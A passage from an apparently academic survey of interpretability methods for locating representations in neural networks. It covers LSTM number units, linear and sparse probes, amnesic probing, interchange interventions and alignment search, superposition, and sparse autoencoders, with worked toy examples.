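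The probe worked well at the subject and for the next few words. Around the attractor its score fell to 0, so the remaining units encoded the attractor's number the same way they had encoded the subject's. Probes on unit 776 or 988 alone stayed accurate throughout. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten together lowered accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did.

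Removing units one at a time could not have revealed this group, because the others compensate for each loss. Unit 776 meets the conditions for a feature-detector in being sensitive to plural subjects and causally efficacious, but it is unique only in carrying the subject's number past another noun. At least ten other units also carry the number immediately after the subject.

### Finding the units that control the gates

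The gates of 776 and 988 have to open and close at the right words, so something in the network must track the structure of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues looked for it with a probe, a linear model trained on the hidden state of all units to predict how many phrases were still unfinished at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this count rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Because the count tends to grow with a word's position, they selected 4,033 words for which count and position were not correlated. The probe explained 85 per cent of the variation in the count on new examples.

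Lakretz and colleagues next picked out the units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the average. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against this step, because correlated units can make a probe's weights misleading. Lakretz and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they removed the selected units together and compared the damage with that from removing 1,000 random sets of the same size. Removing the selected units impaired agreement significantly more in four of the five tests with an intervening noun, and the difference in the fifth just missed significance.

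One of these syntax units, number 1150, was easy to interpret. Its activity rises after the subject, stays high until the verb however much text comes between, and then drops. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units are exceptionally positive, and those to their input gates are exceptionally negative. While 1150 is active, it pushes the number units to keep their stored values and block input from new nouns. The other syntax units had no such clear role. Researchers identified the best-understood part of this circuit by combining the methods. They used a probe's weights to find candidate units, then tested them with ablation and by examining the connection weights.

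### Several answers to one where-question

Both studies found that the second layer matters most. Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to locate grammatical number in a component at a particular word, but did not identify individual units. Lakretz and colleagues identified units through ablation, but each ablation removes a unit for the whole sentence, so the evidence about timing comes from the recordings and the extra probes.

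Together, the two studies suggest that the location of the subject's number changes as the network reads. After "boys" in "the boys near the car greet", unit 776 and the short-range units all carry the plural. After "car", unit 776 still carries it, but the short-range units carry the singular. If the subject had been "boy", unit 988 would have kept its number instead. This may explain the two codes in the temporal generalisation matrix. The short-range units may contribute to the code at the subject while the number units provide the stable one, but neither study tested this directly.

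The two studies differ on where errors begin. Giulianelli and colleagues found that when the network chose the wrong verb, the subject's number was already harder to decode at the subject itself. Lakretz and colleagues observed, without measuring it systematically, that the number units nearly always hold the right number even when the network chooses the wrong verb, and they suspect interference from the short-range units. Both could be right, because a probe on the whole layer weighs many units at once, so the short-range units could distort its result even while unit 776 holds the right number. The test sentences also differed, as Giulianelli's group took them from Wikipedia and Lakretz's group wrote its own.

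A third method locates number in a path through several components over time. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) estimated how strongly the subject's number affects the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. They used the chain rule of calculus to divide this influence among all the routes through gates and units from subject to verb. Most of it followed one route, which included the same two units. An attractor contributed in the opposite direction along an equivalent route, without weakening the subject's contribution, and the network erred when the attractor's contribution was larger.

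The network's choice of a singular verb may depend partly on something other than the subject. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) divides the same network's activations into parts due to particular words and parts due to its fixed constants. It finds that plural verbs depend strongly on the subject but singular verbs do not, and concludes that singular is a default built into the network. But removing unit 988 reduces accuracy for singular subjects almost to chance, which would not be expected if singular were simply the default.

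### Other copies and larger models

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the search in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They used Gulordava's Italian network and 19 new ones that differed only in their random starting weights. In all 20, removing fewer than four units brought accuracy to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Training such networks therefore seems to regularly produce a small set of number units. However, unit 815 of Gulordava's Italian network stores both grammatical numbers, as positive and negative values, while other networks have units for one number only. "Unit 776" therefore refers to a unit in one trained network, and a copy trained from different starting weights may distribute number information among its units differently.

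Such a small store can also hold the number of only one subject at a time. In sentences with one long dependency inside another, such as "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the Italian network kept the number of "boy" but did worse than chance on the inner verb, "watches".

Today's transformers differ from this LSTM in size and design. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) analyses agreement in models with up to 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. A transformer doesn't need gates like those that protect unit 776, because an attention head can retrieve the subject's number when the model predicts the verb.

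Agreement can still have a fairly precise location in a transformer. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied pythia-1b, a transformer with about 131,000 units in its multi-layer perceptrons. They found that 18 of these units and one attention head account for most of the agreement behaviour. Ten of the units act at the subject's position and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb, so locating the circuit requires specifying the word position as well as the unit. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb form. The researchers chose some of the units by hand, and they don't regard the circuit as the complete mechanism.

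Other work on transformers has found that single units are a poor guide to where a representation is. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for grammatical number in pythia-70m using sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite an activation vector as a short list of active features. When they removed the "plural" features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. The corresponding "singular" features had less effect, and the results were similar in two larger models. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of a mark, much as Jumelet and colleagues had concluded for the LSTM.

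The location can also move during training. Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of its training, when two attention heads in its last layers carried the subject's number to the verb. By about an eighth of the way through training, a different head had become the most important, although accuracy had hardly changed. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of a smaller model. In every run, the three most important heads at the end were not the same as those just after the model learned the task.

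## Making probes more specific about location

A probe that reads a whole layer can locate a feature only to that layer. In the agreement studies, researchers narrowed the location by training separate probes for each component and word position, and by ablating the units with the largest probe weights. More systematic methods compare layers, limit the probe to a few units, or use what the probe finds to change the network.

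### The layer with the best score

The simplest approach is to train the same kind of probe on every layer and compare the scores. Ivanova and colleagues mention an early study that did this and found that objects gradually become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers of object-recognition networks. The layer with the highest score may neither compute the feature nor use it, so the score alone does not establish the feature's location.

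Suppose layer 4 of a transformer works out whether the subject is plural and adds the result to the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 6 reads it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the result stays there in later layers unless something cancels it. A linear probe might give these invented scores:

| Layer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 88 | 90 | 95 | 91 |

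The probe scores best at layer 8, perhaps because another component has removed a signal that interfered with it. The network no longer uses the feature by then. The jump in score between layers 2 and 4 is a better clue to where the network computes the feature, though removing interference can also cause a jump. The scores don't show that the network uses the feature at layer 6. Hu and colleagues describe a similar gap in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise the object.

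Changing a layer's activations shows whether the output depends on them, but not necessarily where the network processes the information they carry. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm a network's output even if the network processed parts of speech only several layers later. The experiment would show that the information passes through the early layer.

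### Ranking units by a probe's weights

The obvious way to locate a representation within a layer is to look at the probe's weights. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) trained linear probes on the activations of LSTM-based translation and language models, then ranked the units by the absolute size of their weights in the probe.

To reduce the risk that the probe ignores one of two identical units, Dalvi and colleagues added two penalties to its error, a combination known as the elastic net:

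penalty = λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

The first term pushes small weights towards zero. The second penalises the sum of squared weights, which favours sharing weight among similar units. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two identical units reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5.

To check the ranking for English parts of speech, Dalvi and colleagues kept a tenth of the translation model's units and set the rest to zero in the probe's input. They also trained new probes on the selected units alone.

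| Units available | Original probe (%) | New probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | – |
| Highest-ranked tenth | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Lowest-ranked tenth | 15.8 | 80.6 |

The original probe fails on the lowest-ranked units because it gave them very small weights. A new probe trained on the same units does much better, so part-of-speech information is spread widely, though somewhat concentrated in the top-ranked units. As a baseline, choosing each word's most frequent part of speech scores 91.6 per cent, only 1.9 points below the full probe, so much of any probe's success may come from identifying the word.

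Some features were concentrated in far fewer units than others. Much of the probe's weight for months of the year was on a couple of units, while for nouns and verbs it was spread over several dozen. The ten words that most activated one unit were nine months and "presidential". *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used a similar probe on transformers and found that units specialised in word-level information were more common in the lower layers, while units specialised in syntax were more common in the higher layers.

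Units that are useful to a probe may matter less than others to the network's performance. Dalvi and colleagues also ranked units by how closely their activity matched that of some unit in another network trained for the same task. Ablating the top units in this ranking harmed translation more than ablating the top units in the probes' rankings for grammar or meaning.

### Choosing units by how well they predict

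Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that correlated units and the choice of penalty would distort a ranking based on weights. They chose units by how well those units predict the feature. They call this intrinsic probing because it studies how a representation is organised internally. An exact search is infeasible because there are too many possible sets of units. Even choosing 50 of 768 units one at a time would mean training about 38,000 probes for each feature.

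One solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each value of a feature, such as past or present tense, it records the average activation vector and how much each pair of units varies together. It models the vectors for that value as a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of a bell curve. To get the probe for a smaller set of units, one deletes the entries for the others.

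Suppose one unit averages 2 for the past tense and 0 for the present, with a variance of 1 for each. At an activation of 1.5, the past-tense curve is about 2.7 times as high as the present-tense curve. If both tenses are equally common, the probe therefore gives the past tense a probability of 73 per cent. The search starts with the unit that predicts new examples best, then repeatedly adds the unit that improves the predictions most.

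Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this method to 36 languages and two sources of word vectors. For BERT, an early transformer language model, about 35 of the 768 entries in each vector were enough for most grammatical features, and adding more helped little. For fastText, a simpler system that gives each word the same vector in every context, about 10 were enough.

These numbers describe sets of units sufficient for the probe, and other sets might do equally well. The Gaussian assumption is also wrong for some units. The estimated information sometimes fell after the search added a unit, although the true amount can't fall. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirms this weakness and proposes a probe that shares one set of parameters across all subsets of units. This probe generally outperformed a linear probe of the kind Dalvi and colleagues used.

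### Probes that may use only k units

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) set in advance the number of units, k, that a probe can use. Their k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights. To choose the units, they first discard those whose average activation hardly changes when the feature is present. They then train a probe on the rest, keep the units with the largest weights, retrain, and repeat until k units are left. When k is small, they can instead use an algorithm that provably finds the best set.

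Gurnee and colleagues probe units in the multi-layer perceptrons. As in AlexNet, a nonlinear step acts on each of these units separately, which is a reason to look for features along the units' own axes. The residual stream has no such step, and they see no reason to expect features to line up with its axes. The BERT vectors came from the output of the final layer, so the count of 35 may partly reflect an arbitrary choice of axes. A random rotation like the one in *Network Dissection* would be a useful check.

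Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. With k = 1, they found units that respond almost only to French text. Setting such a unit to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8 per cent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 units, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has about 524,000. The error on other languages hardly changed. A single unit in a large model can therefore detect French very well even though the model barely relies on it to process French.

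A probe's training examples can also make a unit look more specific than it is. In early layers, many units could distinguish "social security" from phrases containing only one of the two words. But on a much larger body of text, the same units also responded to many unrelated phrases. These unrelated phrases differed from unit to unit, so the sum of three units' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. In this case, the units are specific to the phrase only in combination.

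A probe can need several units even when they don't encode the feature jointly. A probe for athletes, for example, might need several units because each responds to a different sport. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the units are active together for the same athlete. The check doesn't work for a feature such as "living female footballer", which a network could build from separate units for living, female and football.

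A sparse probe can also miss units that duplicate the ones it has found, so Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the first set and searching again. They also warn that scores can be misleading for rare features. One unit that appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.

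### When a ranking reflects the probe

Researchers usually test a ranking of units with the same probe that produced it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. A strong probe can predict a feature well even from badly chosen units.

To separate the two, they gave the linear and Gaussian probes each other's rankings, as well as random and reversed ones. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical feature and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In about half of these, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking in the right order. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate, but control tasks showed that it also memorised individual words more.

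Antverg and Belinkov also tested a ranking that needs no probe. It orders units by how much their average activation differs between the values of a feature, such as masculine and feminine. To find out which ranking picks units that the model uses, they shifted the top units towards the average for the other value:

new h = h + α (average for new value − average for old value)

The shift applies only to the selected units, and α is larger for higher-ranked units. If the feature is tense and the method works, "makes" should become "made" rather than "make" or "prepared".

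For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 units of the probe-free ranking made the model predict the right word with the wrong gender in 37 per cent of cases and caused other errors in another 12 per cent. Ablating the same 50 units, by setting them to zero, caused errors in only 1 per cent, and none of these was the right word with the wrong gender. A researcher who relied on ablation would have concluded that the model didn't need these units for gender. Ablation was uninformative in most of the experiments, since the researchers could usually remove about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 without affecting the output.

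In the same setting, the linear ranking changed gender in at most about 29 per cent of predictions and the Gaussian ranking in 25 per cent. Across most settings, the probe-free ranking had the greatest effect with the fewest units, although it disturbed more unrelated information. The comparison may favour the probe-free ranking, because it ranks highest the units whose averages differ most, and the shift is largest for those units.

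Rankings still have some value despite this objection. For a given probe, units from the top of any ranking generally predicted the feature better than random units did, and units from the bottom predicted it worse. But a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that it has found the right units, and the intervention test is more convincing.

### Removing what a probe finds

A researcher can remove the direction that a probe relies on, instead of looking for units. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed the information about a feature from a layer's activations, ran the rest of the network as usual, and measured how the output changed.

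For a linear probe with one direction w, scaled to length 1, the removal is

new h = h − (w · h) w

In the two-unit network B, where each unit mixes the subject's number with the verb's tense, the probe for number has the weights (0.71, 0.71). For a plural subject in the past tense, the activation vector is (0, 1.41), and removing its component along the probe's weights gives (−0.71, 0.71). For a singular subject in the past tense, the activation vector is (−1.41, 0), and the removal gives the same result. Later layers then receive no information about number, but they can still recover the tense perfectly. This locates number along a direction that doesn't correspond to any single unit.

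In a real layer, a new probe can often still decode the feature after the first probe's direction is removed. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains one probe after another and removes each one's direction until linear probes do no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could decode a feature did not show whether the model used that feature for its main task.

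Repeated removal can damage unrelated information, so its effect should be compared with the effect of removing random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) made this comparison for three removal methods. In two out of three cases, random removal affected the main task more than INLP did, so the INLP result was not evidence that the model used the feature. Mean projection and LEACE passed this test. Mean projection removes the differences between the classes' average vectors, and LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. When the researchers gave the models the correct values of the removed feature, performance also recovered better with these two methods, which suggests that the methods had removed less unrelated information.

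Even a precise removal can be hard to interpret. Other components may compensate for the loss, so a small effect may understate the removed component's usual role. Hu and colleagues describe the opposite problem in zebra finches. Silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch from singing, but finches with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution.

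### Swapping values between two runs

An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction than removal does, because it replaces a value with a different one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where." The researcher first proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then looks for the parts of the network that hold them.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the toy network adds two one-sided differences and that unit B holds the second, which is the amount by which right exceeds left. The experiment to test this has four steps.

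1. Run the network on a source picture, with halves of (0.1, 0.6), and record B's activation, which is 0.5.
2. Run it on a base picture, (0.7, 0.2), but overwrite B's activation of 0 with the recorded 0.5. The output is now 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
3. Make the same swap in the proposed algorithm. The first difference is 0.5, from the base picture, and the second is 0.5, from the source picture, so the answer is also 1.
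4. Repeat this with many pairs of pictures and measure how closely the two outputs agree. This score is the interchange intervention accuracy, which is 1 if they always match.

If B had held something else, such as total brightness, the swap would have produced the wrong number. The experiment also puts the network in an unusual state, since no picture makes A and B positive at the same time. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines such states. They are a reason for caution, because a network's behaviour in them may not reflect how it normally works.

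Swapping single units fails when the variable is distributed across several units. Suppose that in network B the base sentence has a plural subject and a past-tense verb, which gives the vector (0, 1.41), and the source sentence has a singular subject and a present-tense verb, which gives (0, −1.41). Swapping the first unit changes nothing, and swapping the second changes both number and tense.

Geiger and colleagues therefore search for a suitable direction or group of directions. Their method, distributed alignment search, appears in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It starts with a rotation of the layer's axes and assigns some of the new axes to the variable. It swaps the values on those axes between two runs, rotates the vector back, and lets the network finish. If the output differs from the algorithm's prediction,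 the search adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. When the variable has one axis r of length 1, the swap is

new h = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) r

In network B, the search should find r = (0.71, 0.71). The swap then turns (0, 1.41) into (−1.41, 0), the vector for a singular subject with a past-tense verb. A probe for number would find the same direction by predicting labels. Alignment search instead chooses a direction by its effect on the network's output, so a successful result is evidence that the network uses the direction as well as that number can be decoded from it.

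Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether two items are equal and one on whether one word's meaning entails another's, as "dog" entails "animal". But when they examined the entailment representation more closely, they could break it down into parts that represented the identity of the words, so the network may have no separate place for the relation between them. The equality representation didn't break down in this way.

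The original search also requires the researcher to try different numbers of axes. *Boundless* distributed alignment search, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns how many to use. It gives each axis a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value to swap, and adjusts these numbers along with the rotation.

### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

A swap can succeed even if the network does not normally use the swapped direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an intervention can activate a usually dormant pathway, which then changes the output as if a feature had changed.

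An invented network with three units shows how this can happen. The "working" unit is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. The "unread" unit has the same values, but nothing later in the network reads it. The "idle" unit is 0 for every sentence, though changing it would change the output. The output is the working unit plus twice the idle unit, and a positive output produces a plural verb.

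| Intervention on a plural sentence | Unread | Idle | Working | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap in the unread unit from a singular sentence | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap in the idle unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap along (0.71, 0.71) for unread and idle | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Swap in the working unit | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Swapping the unread unit or the idle unit alone doesn't change the verb, but swapping along a direction that combines them flips it, because the difference in the unread unit pushes the idle unit away from 0. A probe on that direction would also predict number perfectly, so both methods would identify a location that plays no part in how the network normally chooses the verb.

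Makelov and colleagues examine what further evidence would justify trusting a result from swapping directions, and they don't conclude that the method is unsuitable for interpretability. The example suggests two checks. A researcher can split the direction into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, then swap each separately. The researcher can also check whether the part that changes the output varies with the feature on ordinary inputs. In a real network, almost any learned direction will contain something that later layers don't use, so finding such a part doesn't discredit a result unless the effect of the swap depends on it.

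Sutter and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2025. Alignment search looks for a rotation that maps activations to variables. If researchers instead allow any invertible map, including very complicated nonlinear ones, they can match almost any algorithm to a network.

Treating the map as a lookup table shows why. Suppose every input produces a different activation vector, and the network and the algorithm always give the same answers. The map can assign each vector whatever values the algorithm's variables have for that input. After a swap, the new combination of values may belong to another input. The map then returns that input's activation vector, for which the network already gives the right answer. If the combination belongs to no input, the map can return any unused vector that leads to the required output. The match can be perfect even if the network works in a completely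 different way, so the match doesn't locate anything.

The natural reply is to restrict the map, just as researchers restrict probes, but the restriction has to be fairly tight. The toy network adds one-sided differences, yet an invertible linear map also matches its activations to the rival algorithm, which subtracts the smaller brightness from the larger. The map's new coordinates are the larger value, (A + B + C)/2, the smaller value, (C − A − B)/2, and B. Suppose the base picture is (0.7, 0.2) and the source picture is (0.9, 0.3). Replacing the base's larger value with the source's 0.9 gives A = 0.7, B = 0 and C = 1.1. The network then outputs 0.7, exactly the same result as the rival algorithm, and the match is just as good for every other pair of pictures.

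No rotation of the toy network's axes gives this false match, which supports restricting the map to rotations, as distributed alignment search does. But if unit C had weights of 0.71 instead of 1, a rotation would match the rival algorithm too, even though C has no influence on the output. Restricting the map therefore assumes something about how networks encode variables, and the result depends on whether that assumption is correct.

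Two further checks don't depend on choosing the right kind of map. The first is to run the same search on an untrained network, with the map given the same freedom to fit, as Hewitt and Liang did with probes. If the score is equally high, it comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. The second is to remove whatever doesn't affect the output before searching. With C set to zero, the toy network still computes contrast correctly, but (0.7, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.1) now produce identical activations. No map, however complicated, can then recover the larger value in each pair, so the rival algorithm no longer fits. This check is much harder to apply to a large trained network, where few units are completely unused.

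## Whether a direction in activation space counts as a place

Zednik holds that a probe can show only that a representation is somewhere in the system. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes probing as a method "for localizing representation". Chalmers has in mind a researcher who picks a set of units, which may be one layer out of many, and probes them for a feature such as "cat". The location is then that set of units. The arithmetic network in Zednik's example has only one hidden layer, so it allowed no such choice. So far, the two philosophers differ only over whether a layer is small enough to count as a place.

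The weights of a linear probe also define a direction, which is more specific than a layer. If directions are places, a probe that finds the right direction has located a representation precisely, and Zednik's verdict is wrong even within a single layer.

### What a direction shares with a unit

Researchers can do almost everything with a direction that they can do with a unit. They can specify it exactly with a list of weights, read the value along it, and change that value. In the two-unit network B, where each unit mixes the subject's number with the verb's tense, reversing the value along the direction for number, (0.71, 0.71), changes the number and leaves the tense alone. A unit is itself a direction along an axis, so anyone who counts units as places but not other directions has to explain why.

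One explanation is that places, unlike directions, are separate from one another. Infinitely many directions pass through the same two units. If all of them were places, every weighted sum of activations would have a location, including meaningless sums. Similarly, we can measure the temperature difference between two rooms exactly and change it, but it isn't in either room and can't be walled off. If a chip had one circuit per unit, an engineer could cut out the first unit of network B. Cutting out the direction for number would mean removing both circuits, which would also remove the tense.

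This argument shows that a direction is not a hardware place, at least on such a chip. It is weaker against the claim that a direction is an architectural place, because a network's weights single out some directions. In the toy network, the output unit's weights define the direction that carries contrast, and those weights are as much a part of the network's description as the units are. In a large network, the next layer may read thousands of directions, and many of them will mix several features. Still, the objection that there are infinitely many directions is much weaker if we count only those that some later component reads.

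Philosophers discussed a related problem in the early 1990s. Tim van Gelder argued that the important thing about distributed representations is that they are superposed, meaning that the same resources represent several items at once, rather than that they spread over many units. Andy Clark, in *Associative Engines* (1993), calls two representations fully superposed if they use exactly the same resources. By that standard, number and tense are fully superposed in network B, since each uses both units. They are in the same place if places are sets of units, but their directions are at right angles, so they are in two places if directions are places.

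### Layers that favour their own axes

Defenders of units can reply that some layers treat their units differently from other directions. A rule such as "set negative values to 0" acts on each unit separately, so the result depends on which axes the network uses. For example, the rule turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0). The rule leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

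Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes of this kind a privileged basis. No such rule acts on word vectors or a transformer's residual stream, so there is no more reason to count a unit there as a place than any other direction. The reply therefore applies only to units in some layers, such as a transformer's multi-layer perceptrons.

Setting units' negative values to 0 makes features more likely to line up with individual units, but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass ten features through five hidden units that followed this rule. When each feature was present at least half the time, every feature that the network represented had its own unit. When each was present at most 4 per cent of the time, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of units.

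The hidden rule doesn't help this network do its task, so the network is a poor model of real ones. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 units. The usual solution needs two units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, just as the toy network needs both A and B to give the contrast. Here too, each unit represented one feature when features were common and many when they were rare. How far a unit works as a place for a feature therefore depends partly on how common features are in the data.

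### Three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" more narrowly than van Gelder, for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. Network B does not qualify, because it has two features and two units. A layer with three features and two units does. If the features are equally common and equally important, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

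When a feature is present at strength 1, the network adds the feature's direction to the activations. A later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that direction.

| Features present | Activations | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
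| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference. Each feature affects the readings of the other two because the directions are not at right angles. If only one feature is present, setting negative readings to 0 removes all of the interference. If two are present, each reads at half its strength. If all three are present, the activations are the same as if none were. The arrangement therefore works only when features rarely occur together.

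Training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But real layers have many more dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

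Seet and colleagues call superposition a central obstacle to localisation. They argue that attempts to assign a concept to a specific part of a network will typically fail because the concept is spread over overlapping sets of neurons. In the triangle, the first unit responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither unit detects just one feature. But each feature has an exact direction, so assigning it to a part of the network fails only if "part" means a unit or a set of units.

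Under superposition, places overlap even when we define them as directions. In the triangle, removing feature 1's direction from the activations turns feature 2's vector into (0, 0.87), and its reading falls from 1 to 0.75. Feature 3's reading falls by the same amount. In network B, removing the direction for number did not affect tense, because the two directions were perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length 1, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between its direction and all the directions, including its own. For each feature in the triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available.

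### Learning a dictionary of directions

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find the direction only for a feature that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for many directions at once, without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a list of strengths f, most of them 0, and then tries to rebuild h from the list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form:

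f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

Here σ is a rule that prevents negative strengths and keeps most of them at 0, and ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term of the loss is the error in rebuilding h. The second penalises lists with too much activity, and λ sets its weight. The columns of W_dec are directions, and together they form a dictionary. Researchers usually call the entries features, but "entry" avoids confusion with the properties of the input.

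The triangle shows why the penalty helps. Suppose one feature is present at a time, all three are equally common, and S is the sum of the strengths. A dictionary with the entries d₁, d₂ and d₃ describes every vector with one entry at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary with four entries, pointing both ways along each unit's axis, also rebuilds every vector perfectly, but it describes feature 2 with 0.5 of one entry and 0.87 of another, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Its average penalty over the three features is 1.24λ, so training favours the triangle's directions over the units' own axes.

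Entries found this way can closely resemble feature-detectors. Chalmers discusses a dictionary that Anthropic trained in 2024 on the residual stream of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It has 34 million entries, of which about 100 are active at a time. One entry responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplified this entry in the model, its replies kept returning to the bridge. The entry is therefore sensitive and causally efficacious, which are two of Zednik's three conditions. It is a unit of the autoencoder and a direction in Claude's residual stream, but no unit of Claude corresponds to it. Chalmers cautions that other bridges can activate the entry too, and that just under half of the dictionary's entries seemed interpretable, with Claude itself used to interpret them.

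An entry can also be easier to remove cleanly than a bare direction. To ablate entry 1 in the triangle, a researcher subtracts f₁d₁, the entry's strength times its direction. When only feature 2 is present, f₁ is 0, so the subtraction leaves feature 2 at full strength. When two features are present, the removal is still imperfect because interference has already distorted the strengths. The advantage comes from the rule for when the entry is active, so the direction alone does not fully describe what the researcher has located.

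For features that people can label, sparse autoencoder dictionaries have not clearly improved on ordinary probes. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including under difficult conditions like scarce examples and wrong labels. Classifiers built on dictionary entries sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Chalmers thinks the main strength of autoencoders is that they are open-ended and can turn up concepts nobody had anticipated. Someone still has to work out what each entry responds to, which requires knowing what was in the input text or picture.

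### Dictionaries of different sizes

The researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has. If features had definite places, a larger dictionary should contain everything in a smaller one, plus whatever the smaller one had no room for. Leask and colleagues tested a similar idea. They call a set of units of analysis canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not divide into simpler ones). They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

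Two dictionaries can be compared by the cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When entries from a larger dictionary were inserted into a smaller one, those whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce its error, so they carried information that it lacked. For example, an entry for the phrase "make sure" in the 1,536-entry dictionary had no counterpart in the 768-entry one. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 where that entry was active and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's error was 2.52 where it was active and 2.23 elsewhere, a smaller difference. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and a feature's absence from one is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

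Large dictionaries have a different fault, caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own perpendicular direction. A dictionary with six entries represents a blue square as "blue" at strength 1 plus "square" at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an entry for every combination uses only "blue square", at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If the dictionary has enough entries, training will favour the nine combinations over the six features that the network combines to make them.

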